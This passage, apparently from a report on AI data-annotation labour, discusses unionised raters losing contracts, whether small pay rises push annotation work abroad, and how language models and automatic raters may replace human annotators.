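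A similar case followed in early 2024, when about 40 unionised contractors for YouTube Music in Austin lost their work. One of them, Jack Benedict, told Berger and Ivanova (2024), in *Inside YouTube Music’s meltdown*, that the contractors had trained a team in India, supposedly to cover for them during holidays and strikes. The Indian team kept its jobs. Cognizant, the outsourcing firm, said the contract had ended as planned and the Austin workers would get seven weeks' pay while they looked for other roles in the company. Google said it does not choose or change contracts because a supplier's workers have unionised.

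Neither case shows that higher wages drove the work away. Benedict earned little more than $19 an hour and said pay had not risen since 2019, and neither group had yet won a contract. The companies reacted to the union itself if the workers are right, but the work would have moved or ended anyway if the companies are. Appen's raters did win a raise, and a year later Appen announced that Google was ending its contract. That sequence fits the objection but doesn't prove that the raise was the reason.

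Paying for rework would add about $1.50 to a $15 hour in the United States. That should rarely drive a client abroad, because a client who could hire equally good annotators for $2 an hour would already save $13 an hour by moving. Work that stays in the United States despite that gap presumably stays for other reasons, such as language or secrecy. The risk of losing work is greater when two centres in the same city bid within a fraction of a cent of each other, because a 10 percent rise at one of them could easily lose it the contract.

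Some raters expect to lose work over even small pay increases. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour in 2025 and told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he expected to be let go when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. A worker who expects this is unlikely to ask for more money or more time.

Automation may not depend much on wages either. Rosenthal and colleagues also had a language model write conversations, and reviewers accepted 72 percent of them, compared with 69 percent of the external annotators' conversations. The model's conversations drew on fewer different passages, 4.6 on average compared with 7.3, so they were less useful for testing a chatbot on varied material. But software can produce them in a fraction of the time, which would appeal to clients whether they paid annotators $10 or $20 an hour.

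According to Goreja, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Higher pay could still speed up automation by making the investment worthwhile sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. A client can also make automation easier by reducing its requirements. Kirk's team had about 400 style guidelines, which the AI tool could not fully check, and she said the client was reducing them to around 200.
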